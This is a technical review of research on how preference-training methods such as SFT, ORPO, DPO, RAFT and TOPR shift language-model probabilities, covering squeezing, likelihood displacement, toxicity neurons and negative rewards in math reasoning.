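Before designing ORPO, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a base model from Meta with 350 million parameters, on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic. They trained the model only on the chosen response of each pair, but for every batch they also recorded the log-probability of the rejected responses. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose together, and the rejected responses were sometimes more probable.

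This result is evidence against the simplest form of the blind-push reading, under which every response missing from the training set should lose probability. The result fits the earlier example in which good and bad answers share a weight, because a base model learning to hold a conversation becomes more likely to give both kinds of reply.

The pilot shows that imitating good responses can make bad ones more probable, but not how often this happens. It used one small model, which started with no training in dialogue, and one dataset, HH-RLHF. The rejected responses in HH-RLHF aren't reliably bad. Ren and Sutherland (2024), who also used the dataset in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, remark that in many pairs both responses are reasonably good. Hong and colleagues did not track other kinds of text, such as paraphrases of the chosen response or strings of random words, so it is unclear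 whether the rejected responses became more probable because they resembled the chosen ones or because all fluent English became more probable.

ORPO adds a second term to the SFT loss:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left( \log \frac{\text{odds}(y^+)}{\text{odds}(y^-)} \right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P(y)}$$

Here $P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long responses aren't penalized for their length, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. If $P(y)$ is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the term is 0.51 at $\lambda = 1$. Lowering the rejected response's $P(y)$ to 0.2 reduces the term to 0.22. Unlike DPO, ORPO needs no reference model and no separate SFT stage.

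ORPO training with $\lambda = 1$ on the same model and dataset lowered the log-probability of the rejected responses, while that of the chosen ones rose about as much as before. A reward model scored the ORPO model's responses higher than those of an SFT model of the same size 83 percent of the time. The explicit penalty worked in this case, but it could have reversed the earlier rise in the rejected responses' log-probability whatever the cause, so its success doesn't show that SFT lacked a downward push.

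### How one update spreads

Ren and Sutherland followed many more kinds of response. Their method uses the three-factor formula that came up earlier in connection with shared parameters. For a training example $u$ and any other example $o$, one update with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\Delta \log \pi(o) \approx -\eta\, A(o)\, K(o, u)\, G(u)$$

where $\pi$ stands for the model's probabilities, $G$ for the gradient on the logits, $K$ for the overlap in parameters and $A$ for the effect of the softmax.

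The paper introduces it with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. When the network trains on an image of a 4, the update raises the logit of "4" for that image, and $K$ determines how much the update changes that logit for other images.

The probability of "4" rises for another image of a 4. It also rises somewhat for an image of a 9, because nines look like fours, and hardly changes for a digit that looks different. These effects add up over training, so the finished network gives images of fours a higher probability of being a 9 than of being most other digits.

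In a language model, the prompt and the response so far take the place of the image. Training on one response raises its probability and pushes up the probability of responses the model treats as similar, while the softmax pushes down every response except the one being trained on. Whether a given response becomes more or less likely depends on which effect is stronger at that point in training. The analysis assumes that the relative influence of examples on one another stays fairly stable, which Ren and Sutherland checked in both digit and language models.

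### Responses outside the training set during SFT

For the main experiments, Ren and Sutherland drew 5,000 training examples each from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, another comparison dataset. They used six small models from the Pythia and Qwen 1.5 families, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Every 25 updates, they measured the average log-probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts.

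During SFT, the chosen responses became more probable throughout. The rejected responses became slightly more probable at first and then declined, as did ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen responses and good responses to unrelated prompts from the test set. Ren and Sutherland attribute the decline to the gradient shrinking as the model fits its demonstrations, which weakens the pull from similar examples so that the downward pressure dominates.

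The ORPO pilot may have captured only the early part of this curve, but that is a guess, because Ren and Sutherland used different models and the pilot doesn't seem to have been directly replicated. Their results do show that a rise in the probability of rejected responses can be temporary.

Imitation first raised the probabilities of both rejected responses and rephrasings of good ones, then lowered both. The blind-push reading predicts this shared movement once its account of the early phase is corrected. The rephrasings are the better test of it, because they mean nearly the same thing as the demonstration and a developer would want them to become more likely.

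Ren and Sutherland tested text unlike the demonstrations by shuffling the words of each chosen response and by generating sequences of random words. Both kinds of text lost probability throughout SFT, which confirms that imitation has a general downward effect on the probability of other text. The practical benefit is small, because these sequences were already so improbable that no user would ever see one.

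By contrast, the model became steadily more likely to answer a question with the good answer to a different training question, because training kept raising that answer's probability for its own question. SFT therefore raised the probability of responses that were plainly bad for their prompts, even though every demonstration was correct. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this effect explains some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases it learned for another.

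### Where the probability goes during DPO

DPO directly penalizes the rejected response, and Ren and Sutherland found that the probability of that response fell faster than the probabilities of its rephrasings. Rephrasings of rejected responses fell faster than rephrasings of chosen ones, although neither kind appeared in training. The penalty therefore carried over to similar text, as a developer would hope. But the probability of every kind of response they tracked fell, including the chosen responses, which fell more slowly than the rejected ones.

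Since probabilities sum to one, the probability of other outputs had to rise. Ren and Sutherland measured the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response. The sum over all positions rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. By comparison, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose from −130 to −90 during SFT. The top tokens don't form a text the model would write, because each is predicted from the preceding words of the chosen response, but their rise shows how sharply the model's predictions had narrowed.

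Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and it follows from the softmax. Reversing an imitation step on one response raises every other response's logit in proportion to that response's probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. In the invented example below, each response has its own logit. The last two columns show the result of one reversed step of size 1, targeting the least likely response in one column and the most likely in the other.

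| Response | Before | After pushing down the unlikely response | After pushing down the most likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely response | 80% | 89.3% | 74.9% |
| Good alternative | 10% | 5.5% | 12.6% |
| Another good alternative | 9% | 4.9% | 11.3% |
| Unlikely response | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The unlikely response had a probability of only 1%, yet pushing it down also reduced the probability of each good alternative by almost half. All of the lost probability went to the most likely response, which would happen whether or not that response was good. Pushing down the most likely response, by contrast, spreads its probability over the alternatives.

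This is a reason to train on the model's own samples. Datasets written by people or other models contain many rejected responses that the current model would almost never produce, and penalising those causes the most squeezing. The model's own samples are usually fairly likely, so penalising them causes less.

DPO also pushes the chosen response up. In the earlier four-response example, the two pushes cancelled for every response outside the pair, but they cancel fully only when both act on the same logits. Two real responses differ from some token onwards, and after that token each push acts on predictions in a different context. The pushes then cancel only partly, so squeezing can occur.

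Ren and Sutherland's counterintuitive remedy was to run SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected responses were no longer unlikely when DPO began to push them down. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one trained normally and won 47 percent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 percent, or 60 percent with Claude as the judge. Other responses also lost probability more slowly. Making bad responses more likely first can therefore make a negative signal more effective, at least in models of this size.

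Later work has reproduced the squeezing effect mostly in simple settings. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced it in small classifiers. Those results confirm the softmax arithmetic but add little evidence about large models. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that take images as well as text, and attributes the effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already rates as poor.

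Training on the model's own samples reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a form of squeezing in reinforcement learning. When training lowers the probability of a wrong token, each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so a valid but unusual line of reasoning gains almost nothing and the model may end up using a single approach. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the framework to GRPO, an on-policy algorithm, and defines a score for identifying, before an update, which tokens would do harm.

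### Likelihood displacement

A fall in the chosen response's probability matters only if a worse response gains the lost probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied which responses gain probability when the chosen one loses it, an effect called likelihood displacement. The preference loss can improve even while the chosen response becomes less probable, because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. That gap widens if both fall and the rejected one falls further.

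They began with the simplest case they could construct. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After a pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained the model with DPO on a single prompt and a single pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten prompts, and some of the tokens whose probability rose.

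| Model | Preferred and rejected tokens | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes (other spellings) |

The largest fall, in the last row, is harmless because "yes" in lowercase or with a leading space means the same as "Yes". In the other rows, training a model to prefer one of two similar answers made the opposite answer more likely. This also happened in base models without SFT and with IPO, another method for training on comparisons.

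Squeezing can't be the whole explanation here, since both pushes act on the same logits. Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how models represent words. A model computes a token's logit by comparing its internal state with a list of numbers for that token, and similar words have similar lists. Suppose each token has only one number, for how strongly the word expresses denial, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. The logit is this number times the model's state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state in the direction of the difference between their numbers, $1 - 2 = -1$. Moving it by one unit lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, which widens the gap as intended, but also raises the logit of "Yes" by 1.

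The same principle applies in a real model, where the lists have thousands of entries and training adjusts them as well. Most of what the two answers have in common cancels out in the difference, and the update favours whatever is most unlike the rejected answer.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the model's internal states over the positions of the preferred and rejected responses. The score is

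$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

where the first term is large when the two sums point in similar directions. They sorted comparisons by this score and trained models separately on subsets of 512. On UltraFeedback, the preferred responses lost more probability in the subsets with higher scores, and in the subsets with low scores they gained. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, which earlier researchers had suggested as a warning sign, predicted almost nothing.

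### When training on refusals reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request from the model, and a second model labelled each one as a refusal or not. Refusals always ranked above compliance, and a reward model ranked responses with the same label. After DPO, Gemma refused 54.8 percent of the training requests, down from 80.5 percent, and Llama refused 33.4 percent, down from 74.4 percent. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

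The two models already refused most of the time, so in over 70 percent of the pairs both responses were refusals. DPO then lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, much as it did with "Never" and "No", and some of that probability went to compliant responses. Training only on pairs of compliant answers had the same effect. The rejected responses came from the models' own output, so sampling from the model doesn't by itself prevent displacement.

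Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Most of these pairs had one refusal and one compliant answer. Adding an SFT term for the preferred response also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less. Filtering still worked when it kept up to 15 percent of the data, but not more, so it requires discarding most of the data. A third dataset, with human labels and responses from a wide range of models, needed no filtering.

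This experiment qualifies the idea that RLHF teaches a model "what not to do". Each rejected refusal received a negative signal, but only for being worse than another refusal. Imitation specifies a response that should become more likely, and a penalty specifies one that should become less likely. In both cases, the softmax determines how the probabilities of other responses change to compensate. A comparison specifies one response of each kind, but its loss doesn't control what happens to responses outside the pair.

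*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) also found displacement when training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise posts. Of the chosen responses that had lost probability after one pass of DPO, 99.99 percent lost more in the second pass. SquaredPO, a variant that replaces the KL penalty behind DPO with a different measure of distance, cut this to 10.91 percent. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the fall in the probability of chosen responses was largely absent in its DPO runs, which included an SFT term, but it had no run without that term for comparison.

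Displacement is often harmless. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved many models' ability to follow instructions, where many other good responses usually remain when one becomes less likely. Displacement is more likely to do harm in mathematics, where few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier papers that found DPO tended to worsen mathematical or other reasoning.

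The log-probability of a few fixed responses also doesn't measure how often a model writes something equally bad in other words. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measured how often models fail at each stage of OLMo-2 7B, using prompts designed to elicit advice that puts warmth ahead of the user's goal. On one family of prompts, the base and SFT models both failed 52.3 percent of the time, and the model after DPO failed 13.8 percent of the time. On a different family, where the failures had more to do with not following instructions, SFT reduced failures a good deal and accounted for most of the improvement. However, the two stages used different data, so the result can't be credited to the negative signal alone.

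### Whether the tendency is still in the network

Training can make a bad response improbable either by removing the mechanism that produced it or by keeping the model from activating that mechanism. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) investigated which of these happened in GPT-2 medium, an older OpenAI model. They built 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one that a toxicity classifier had steered towards abuse, and trained the model on them with DPO. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

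To find what had changed, Lee and colleagues looked at the model's neurons. Each neuron has one set of weights that detects a pattern in the model's internal state and another that it adds to the state when it detects the pattern. The researchers identified 128 neurons whose additions made the text more toxic, some by making swear words more likely. DPO barely changed these neurons' weights. Instead, it made many tiny changes in earlier layers, which shifted the internal state so that the toxic neurons became less active.

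Lee and colleagues then multiplied the detecting weights of seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose back to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, with no loss in the model's general ability to predict text. In this model, DPO had bypassed the toxic tendency without removing it. They suggest that the KL penalty encourages this, and they think the result explains why others have been able to undo safety training, sometimes with as few as 100 examples.

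Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The neurons' output weights again hardly changed. But when they set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their post-DPO activity, they recovered only 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's effect, with the highest figure in GPT-2. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of these moved the state away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity.

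In two of the models, setting every neuron that had moved away from toxicity to its post-DPO activity reduced toxicity more than DPO did. In the other two, it reduced toxicity almost as much. The explanation that DPO works by dampening a few neurons is therefore incomplete even for GPT-2 and mostly wrong for the newer models, but the finding that DPO leaves the original weights nearly intact holds for all four. Both teams compared DPO with the original model and with direct changes to its internal activity, but neither tested SFT on the non-toxic continuations alone, which would have shown whether imitation bypasses the same neurons or leaves them active.

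## Experiments that isolate the negative signal

Neither toxicity study included a model trained by imitation on the same data. Comparing an ordinary SFT model with an RLHF model wouldn't isolate the negative signal, because the two also differ in whose responses they train on and in how much information the judgements carry. To test the claim about imitation, an experiment has to vary the negative signal while holding both of those fixed.

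### Sorting the methods

Tajwar and colleagues sorted common training methods by whether they use fresh samples from the current model and whether they use a negative gradient, an update that explicitly lowers the probability of some responses.

| | Imitation only | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of responses | Pref-FT, offline best-of-N, offline RWR | DPO, IPO |
| Fresh samples from the current model | ReST, online best-of-N, on-policy RWR | REINFORCE, PPO, on-policy DPO |

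Pref-FT is SFT on the chosen response in each comparison. Best-of-N imitates the highest-scoring of several samples. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) imitates every sample but weights each one by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is always positive. With $\beta = 1$, a response with a reward of 1 gets a weight of 2.7 and one with a reward of −1 gets 0.37, so RWR still imitates the bad response, but less strongly.

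Moving across a row of the table adds the negative gradient, and moving down a column adds fresh samples. Methods in the same row also differ in other details, such as how they turn scores into weights, so comparing them does not perfectly isolate the effect of the negative gradient.

### A toy problem with known rewards

Tajwar and colleagues began with a tiny language model of 0.9 million parameters that wrote ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The reward was the average over the tokens. In one version, token number $a$ earned

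$$e^{-\left(\frac{a-70}{10}\right)^2}$$

so token 70 earned 1, token 60 or 80 earned 0.37, and token 40 almost nothing. The starting model mostly wrote low-numbered tokens, so good responses were rare. In the other version the peak was at token 20, close to what the model already wrote.

To isolate the effect of the negative gradient, one experiment trained several methods on the same fixed responses from the starting model, ten per prompt, with exact rewards. Plain best-of-N imitated the best of the ten. A variant did the same and also lowered the probability of the other nine. The variant did much better than plain best-of-N in both versions of the problem and roughly matched IPO, which trains on pairs. RWR, which only imitates, like plain best-of-N, did worse than the variant and IPO, though it came closer to IPO when good responses were already common.

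This is strong evidence that a negative signal can help, because the two best-of-N methods had the same prompts, responses and scores. But plain best-of-N discards nine of the ten responses, so the variant also learned from more of the data. RWR used all ten and still did worse than IPO, which suggests that the extra data doesn't explain the whole difference. In a simpler version with one-token responses, best-of-N beat IPO when the reward peaked near the model's usual output.

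### Teaching a model to write less

The next experiments used Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, and an artificial preference for short responses. Length is easy to measure, so the researchers could track the true reward even though the methods learned from comparisons or from a reward model trained on them. The ideal response had no tokens, while the average response in the dataset had 203.

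In the "Min Length" setting, the comparisons contained responses of ordinary length. In "Skew Length", the researchers randomly truncated 95 percent of the responses, so the data covered short responses that the starting model rarely wrote. The table gives the final results for both settings and for the toy problem with rare good responses.

| Method | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Toy reward (higher is better) | Min Length, tokens | Skew Length, tokens |
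|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | No | Yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| On-policy RWR | Yes | No | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The comparison between on-policy RWR and on-policy DPO comes closest to changing only the negative gradient. DPO did better in every setting and was faster, reaching its result in 0.4 hours while RWR took 15.5. Adding fresh samples, by moving from offline to on-policy DPO, made no difference in Min Length but reduced the average in Skew Length from 11.8 tokens to zero.

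PPO fits the pattern less well. It has both ingredients, yet it did worse than offline DPO in Min Length and no better than RWR in Skew Length. The PPO and RWR results also varied a lot. In Min Length, the reported spread around the average was 25 tokens for PPO and 37 for RWR. A negative gradient is evidently not enough, and the form of the loss matters too.

In a third setting, the preferred responses were those closest to the average length of 203 tokens, and the starting model already tended to write responses of about that length. All the methods performed about equally well, including Pref-FT, which only imitates. In the other two settings, DPO clearly beat Pref-FT. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that supervised methods can be enough when good responses are already likely, and that negative gradients and fresh samples help when training has to change the model a lot.

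For a more realistic test, they trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated human preferences, and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. DPO raised both models' scores more than Pref-FT did. Reward models assigned the scores, so the larger gains don't necessarily mean that people would prefer DPO's outputs.

Pref-FT raised the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses in both models, as Hong and colleagues had found in a smaller model. DPO lowered both probabilities in Pythia, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier, but in Mistral it raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Mistral's size and partly to the data. UltraFeedback pairs responses from models of different ability, so the chosen and rejected responses have less in common.

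### Why a penalty can work faster

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, imitating suitably weighted responses can in theory reach the same optimum as reinforcement learning. Tajwar and colleagues argue that the two methods differ in how quickly they reach it. Offline imitation minimises the forward KL divergence from the target probabilities $q$ to the model's probabilities $p$, while KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, which averages over the model's own responses.

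Suppose each response has its own logit, and two responses, 1 and 2, currently have the same probability $p$. After one step of size $\eta$, the log of their odds changes by

$$\text{forward: } \eta\,(q_1 - q_2), \qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\, p\,(\log q_1 - \log q_2)$$

Suppose a good and a bad response each have a probability of 0.3, and their targets are 0.2 and 0.001. A forward KL step of size 1 raises the odds of the good response over the bad one from 1 to 1.2, while a reverse KL step of the same size raises them to 4.9. The reverse step has a larger effect because it depends on the logarithm of the targets' ratio (200), whereas the forward step depends on their difference (0.199).

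If both responses start at 0.01 instead, the forward step still gives odds of 1.2, but the reverse step gives only 1.05. The reverse divergence therefore removes common bad responses quickly but promotes rare good ones slowly. This fits the length experiments, where bad responses were common because nearly everything the model wrote at first was too long.

### Training on only right or only wrong answers

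Mathematics problems with known answers allow a simpler test. A program can mark each of the model's answers right or wrong, and researchers can then train on only the right answers or only the wrong ones. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this with two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. In every run, the model wrote eight answers to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. One run only raised the probability of correct answers, and another only lowered the probability of wrong ones.

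They measured pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Two models with the same pass@1 can differ at larger $k$. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent, but with eight attempts the first still solves 50 percent and the second solves 99.6 percent. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH's test problems and on AIME 2025, a harder competition. PPO and GRPO use both correct and incorrect answers.

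| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, correct answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

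Penalizing wrong answers without rewarding correct ones brought most of the gain on a single attempt. Rewarding correct answers alone did nearly as well on a single MATH attempt and better on AIME, but it made the model's answers less varied. Once the model had four attempts at each MATH problem, it did worse than the model before this training. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are less reliable because the competition has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

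Before this training, the model could already solve nearly every MATH problem within 256 attempts, so lowering the probability of its wrong answers was enough to make the right ones more likely. The same arithmetic produces Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect. It helped here because the penalties fell on the model's own frequent mistakes and the most likely alternatives were often correct.

The results for the other model, Qwen3-4B, support the same conclusion. Qwen3-4B has a mode in which it works through a problem at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with this mode turned off. Training on wrong answers alone raised its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0 percent, close to the 94.5 percent it reaches with the mode on. Training on correct answers alone brought no improvement. The model already had this ability, so the experiment doesn't show that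 penalties can teach a model something it couldn't do before.

Zhu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell noticeably when they trained on wrong answers alone for hundreds of steps. The mixture in the last row of the table avoided this decline. The researchers worked mainly with Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics for their size.

### Two losses that differ by a constant

There is a puzzle in these results. Let $P$ be the probability that the model answers a problem correctly. The loss that Zhu and colleagues give for training on correct answers is $-P$, and the one for training on wrong answers is the probability of a wrong answer:

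$$L_{\text{correct}} = -P, \qquad L_{\text{wrong}} = 1 - P$$

These differ by 1, so their exact gradients are identical, just as a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. The results must therefore differ because real training departs from the exact gradient. It uses a few samples per problem, makes several updates from each batch, limits the size of the changes, and divides each response's loss by its length.

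Sampling alone can produce the loss of variety. Suppose a model has two correct ways of solving a problem, each with its own logit and a probability of 50 percent, and it samples one of them. An imitation step of size 1 raises that solution to 73 percent, so the model will probably write it again, and a second step raises it to 82 percent. Averaged over both possible samples, each step's changes to the logits cancel out, but a single run tends to settle on one solution. Training only on wrong answers makes no update here because both solutions are correct.

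The same mechanism has the opposite effect when training penalizes wrong solutions. If two are equally likely, lowering the probability of the one the model wrote makes it more likely to write the other next time, and training then lowers that one's probability too. Penalties therefore tend to even out random differences in probability, which imitation tends to amplify.

Zhu and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's predictions during training, and the results agree with this account. Entropy fell quickly when they trained the model on correct answers and stayed close to its original level when they trained it on wrong ones. PPO and GRPO were in between. The two kinds of training achieved similar results on a single attempt, so the negative signal's advantage in this experiment was mostly that it kept alternatives available.

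### Imitating only the correct samples

If the sign of the updates matters little for a single attempt, rejection sampling should be nearly as good as reinforcement learning. Xiong, Yao and colleagues tested this in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) with RAFT, which repeats rejection sampling in rounds, drawing four new answers per problem from the current model each time. RAFT++ adds two techniques from PPO. It reweights each token by how much its probability has changed since the model wrote it, and it limits how far one batch can push that probability.

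The training problems came from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and for Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model from Meta.

| Method | Learns from wrong answers | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
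| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ achieved 99 percent of GRPO's improvement with Qwen and 95 percent with Llama. It also beat the REINFORCE runs, which used almost the same loss but gave wrong answers a reward of −1, whereas RAFT++ ignored them. In that comparison, both models did worse with the negative signal than without it.

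RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. By then, the entropy of RAFT++ had dropped sharply. When Xiong and colleagues allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, entropy stayed higher and the later results improved. They suggest that wrong answers help mainly by keeping the model exploring, which agrees with what Zhu and colleagues found. Part of this benefit is evidently available without penalizing wrong answers.

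To find out why REINFORCE did so poorly, Xiong and colleagues then removed different groups of problems from Llama's training. Removing the problems on which all four answers were wrong helped the most, while removing those with four correct answers made little difference. When every answer is wrong, REINFORCE lowers the probability of all of them without any indication of what would be better, and the probability may shift to other wrong answers.

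GRPO avoids this because it subtracts the average reward for each problem. If all four rewards are −1, the average is −1 and all four weights are zero, which drops the problem from the update. Xiong and colleagues attribute GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE to this effect. Subtracting the average in REINFORCE should also drop such problems, but it did not improve the reward in their experiment, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

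These results seem to conflict with the success of training on wrong answers alone, which included problems where none of the model's answers were correct. Problem difficulty may explain part of the difference. The untrained Qwen model fails all eight attempts on about 12 percent of MATH's test problems. A model with 13 percent accuracy, like the untrained Llama on the benchmarks, would fail all four attempts on at least 57 percent of the problems. Penalties work best when the model's other likely answers include correct ones, which is less often the case for a weak model on hard problems.

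The success of rejection sampling is evidence that a model does not need negative updates. The model may still need feedback, since a program judged its answers.

### Negative terms without a floor

Penalties become dangerous when a developer applies them repeatedly to a fixed set of responses. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why. Let $\mu(y)$ be the probability of a response under the model that wrote it and $\pi(y)$ its probability under the model in training. With rewards of 1 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones, training on the fixed set maximises

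$$\sum_{y \text{ correct}} \mu(y) \log \pi(y) \;-\; \sum_{y \text{ wrong}} \mu(y) \log \pi(y)$$

The part of the objective for correct responses has a maximum, because the logarithm of a probability can't exceed zero, but the part for wrong responses grows without limit as their probability falls. A wrong response contributes 4.6 times its $\mu(y)$ when its probability is 1 percent and 13.8 times when it is one in a million. Training can therefore keep improving the objective by making an already negligible response even less likely, which distorts parameters that good responses depend on.

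Fresh sampling prevents this because the model soon stops writing the response, so the program stops penalising it. Tajwar and colleagues saw the same instability in their best-of-N variant and fixed it by penalising a response only while its probability was above a threshold. PPO has a stricter limit. In its usual setting, it stops penalising a wrong response once the response's probability has dropped by 20 percent, which also limits how much it can learn from old data.

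TOPR, the method that Le Roux and colleagues propose, reduces the penalty gradually. Correct responses keep their full weight, as in SFT, while the update for a wrong response is multiplied by

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\, 1\right)$$

If a wrong response had a probability of 10 percent when the model wrote it, its weight falls to a tenth of the original when training lowers that probability to 1 percent, and to a thousandth at 0.01 percent. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective has an upper limit under this weighting, and that it would have no upper limit if the weight stopped falling at any value above zero.

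One experiment tested TOPR on Llama 3 8B with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems, and each method made one pass over the data. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first but then made it worse, until most of its output no longer contained an answer in the required form. TOPR kept improving the model throughout. Training on only the correct solutions was stable but ended with substantially lower accuracy than TOPR.

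Dropping the wrong solutions also leaves less data, so a further experiment changed only their weight. Le Roux and colleagues subtracted a constant $c$ from every reward, giving correct solutions a weight of $1 - c$ and wrong ones $-(1 + c)$. With a fixed dataset, unlike with fresh samples, such a baseline changes what the model learns on average. If a share $p$ of the solutions is correct, their effective share becomes

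$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,(1 - c)}{1 + (1 - 2p)\,c}$$

When half the solutions are correct, $c = 0.7$ gives an effective share of 15 percent, and $c = -1$ removes the wrong solutions from training. Accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH was highest when the effective share was about 10 to 20 percent. On GSM8K, accuracy fell markedly when the share was above 50 percent. Because the solutions were the same at each setting, this is good evidence that wrong answers are useful in themselves when the data are fixed.

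Zhu and colleagues got good results with a similar mixture. They gave correct answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones, so for a model that is right 63 percent of the time, correct answers make up about 15 percent of the total weight. The similarity may be a coincidence, since they used fresh samples and a different model.

Limiting the weight to 1 matters less in ordinary conditions. In the default setup, a method that used the ratio $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ without that limit for all solutions performed as well as TOPR. But when 60 percent of the solutions were wrong and the researchers loosened a standard cap on the size of updates, this method left the model worse than before training, and the share of badly formed solutions rose from 12 to 31 percent. TOPR also did worse under these changes but still improved the model.

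In a later test, Le Roux and colleagues repeated the process several times, each time using new solutions from the latest model. For each problem, they kept one correct solution and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. The model reached 79.6 percent on GSM8K, compared with 75.4 percent when they picked solutions at random. Both versions included wrong solutions, so the gain reflects the balance between correct and wrong ones. The method helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where the model had few correct solutions to learn from.

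### Whether judging is easier than writing

A rival explanation for RLHF's advantage is that judging may be easier than writing for models, as it often is for labellers. A reward model could then learn to judge from fewer examples than a language model needs to learn to write, and reinforcement learning could search for responses that the reward model scores highly. On this account, the negative sign of some updates is incidental to RLHF's advantage.

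For example, when short responses are preferred, a reward model has to learn only the simple rule that the shorter response is better, while a language model trained directly on the same comparisons has to learn how to stop early after every kind of prompt. This difference would explain how fresh samples can help even though they add no new human judgements. In the length experiments, the reward model learned from the same kind of comparisons as offline DPO, yet on-policy DPO did better when the starting model rarely wrote short responses.

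The toy problem is a partial test because the researchers supplied exact rewards, so no method had to learn how to judge. A negative gradient still made a difference when the responses and scores were the same, which should not have happened if the ease of judging were the whole explanation. The ease of judging may still explain why fresh samples help, since this comparison does not settle that question.

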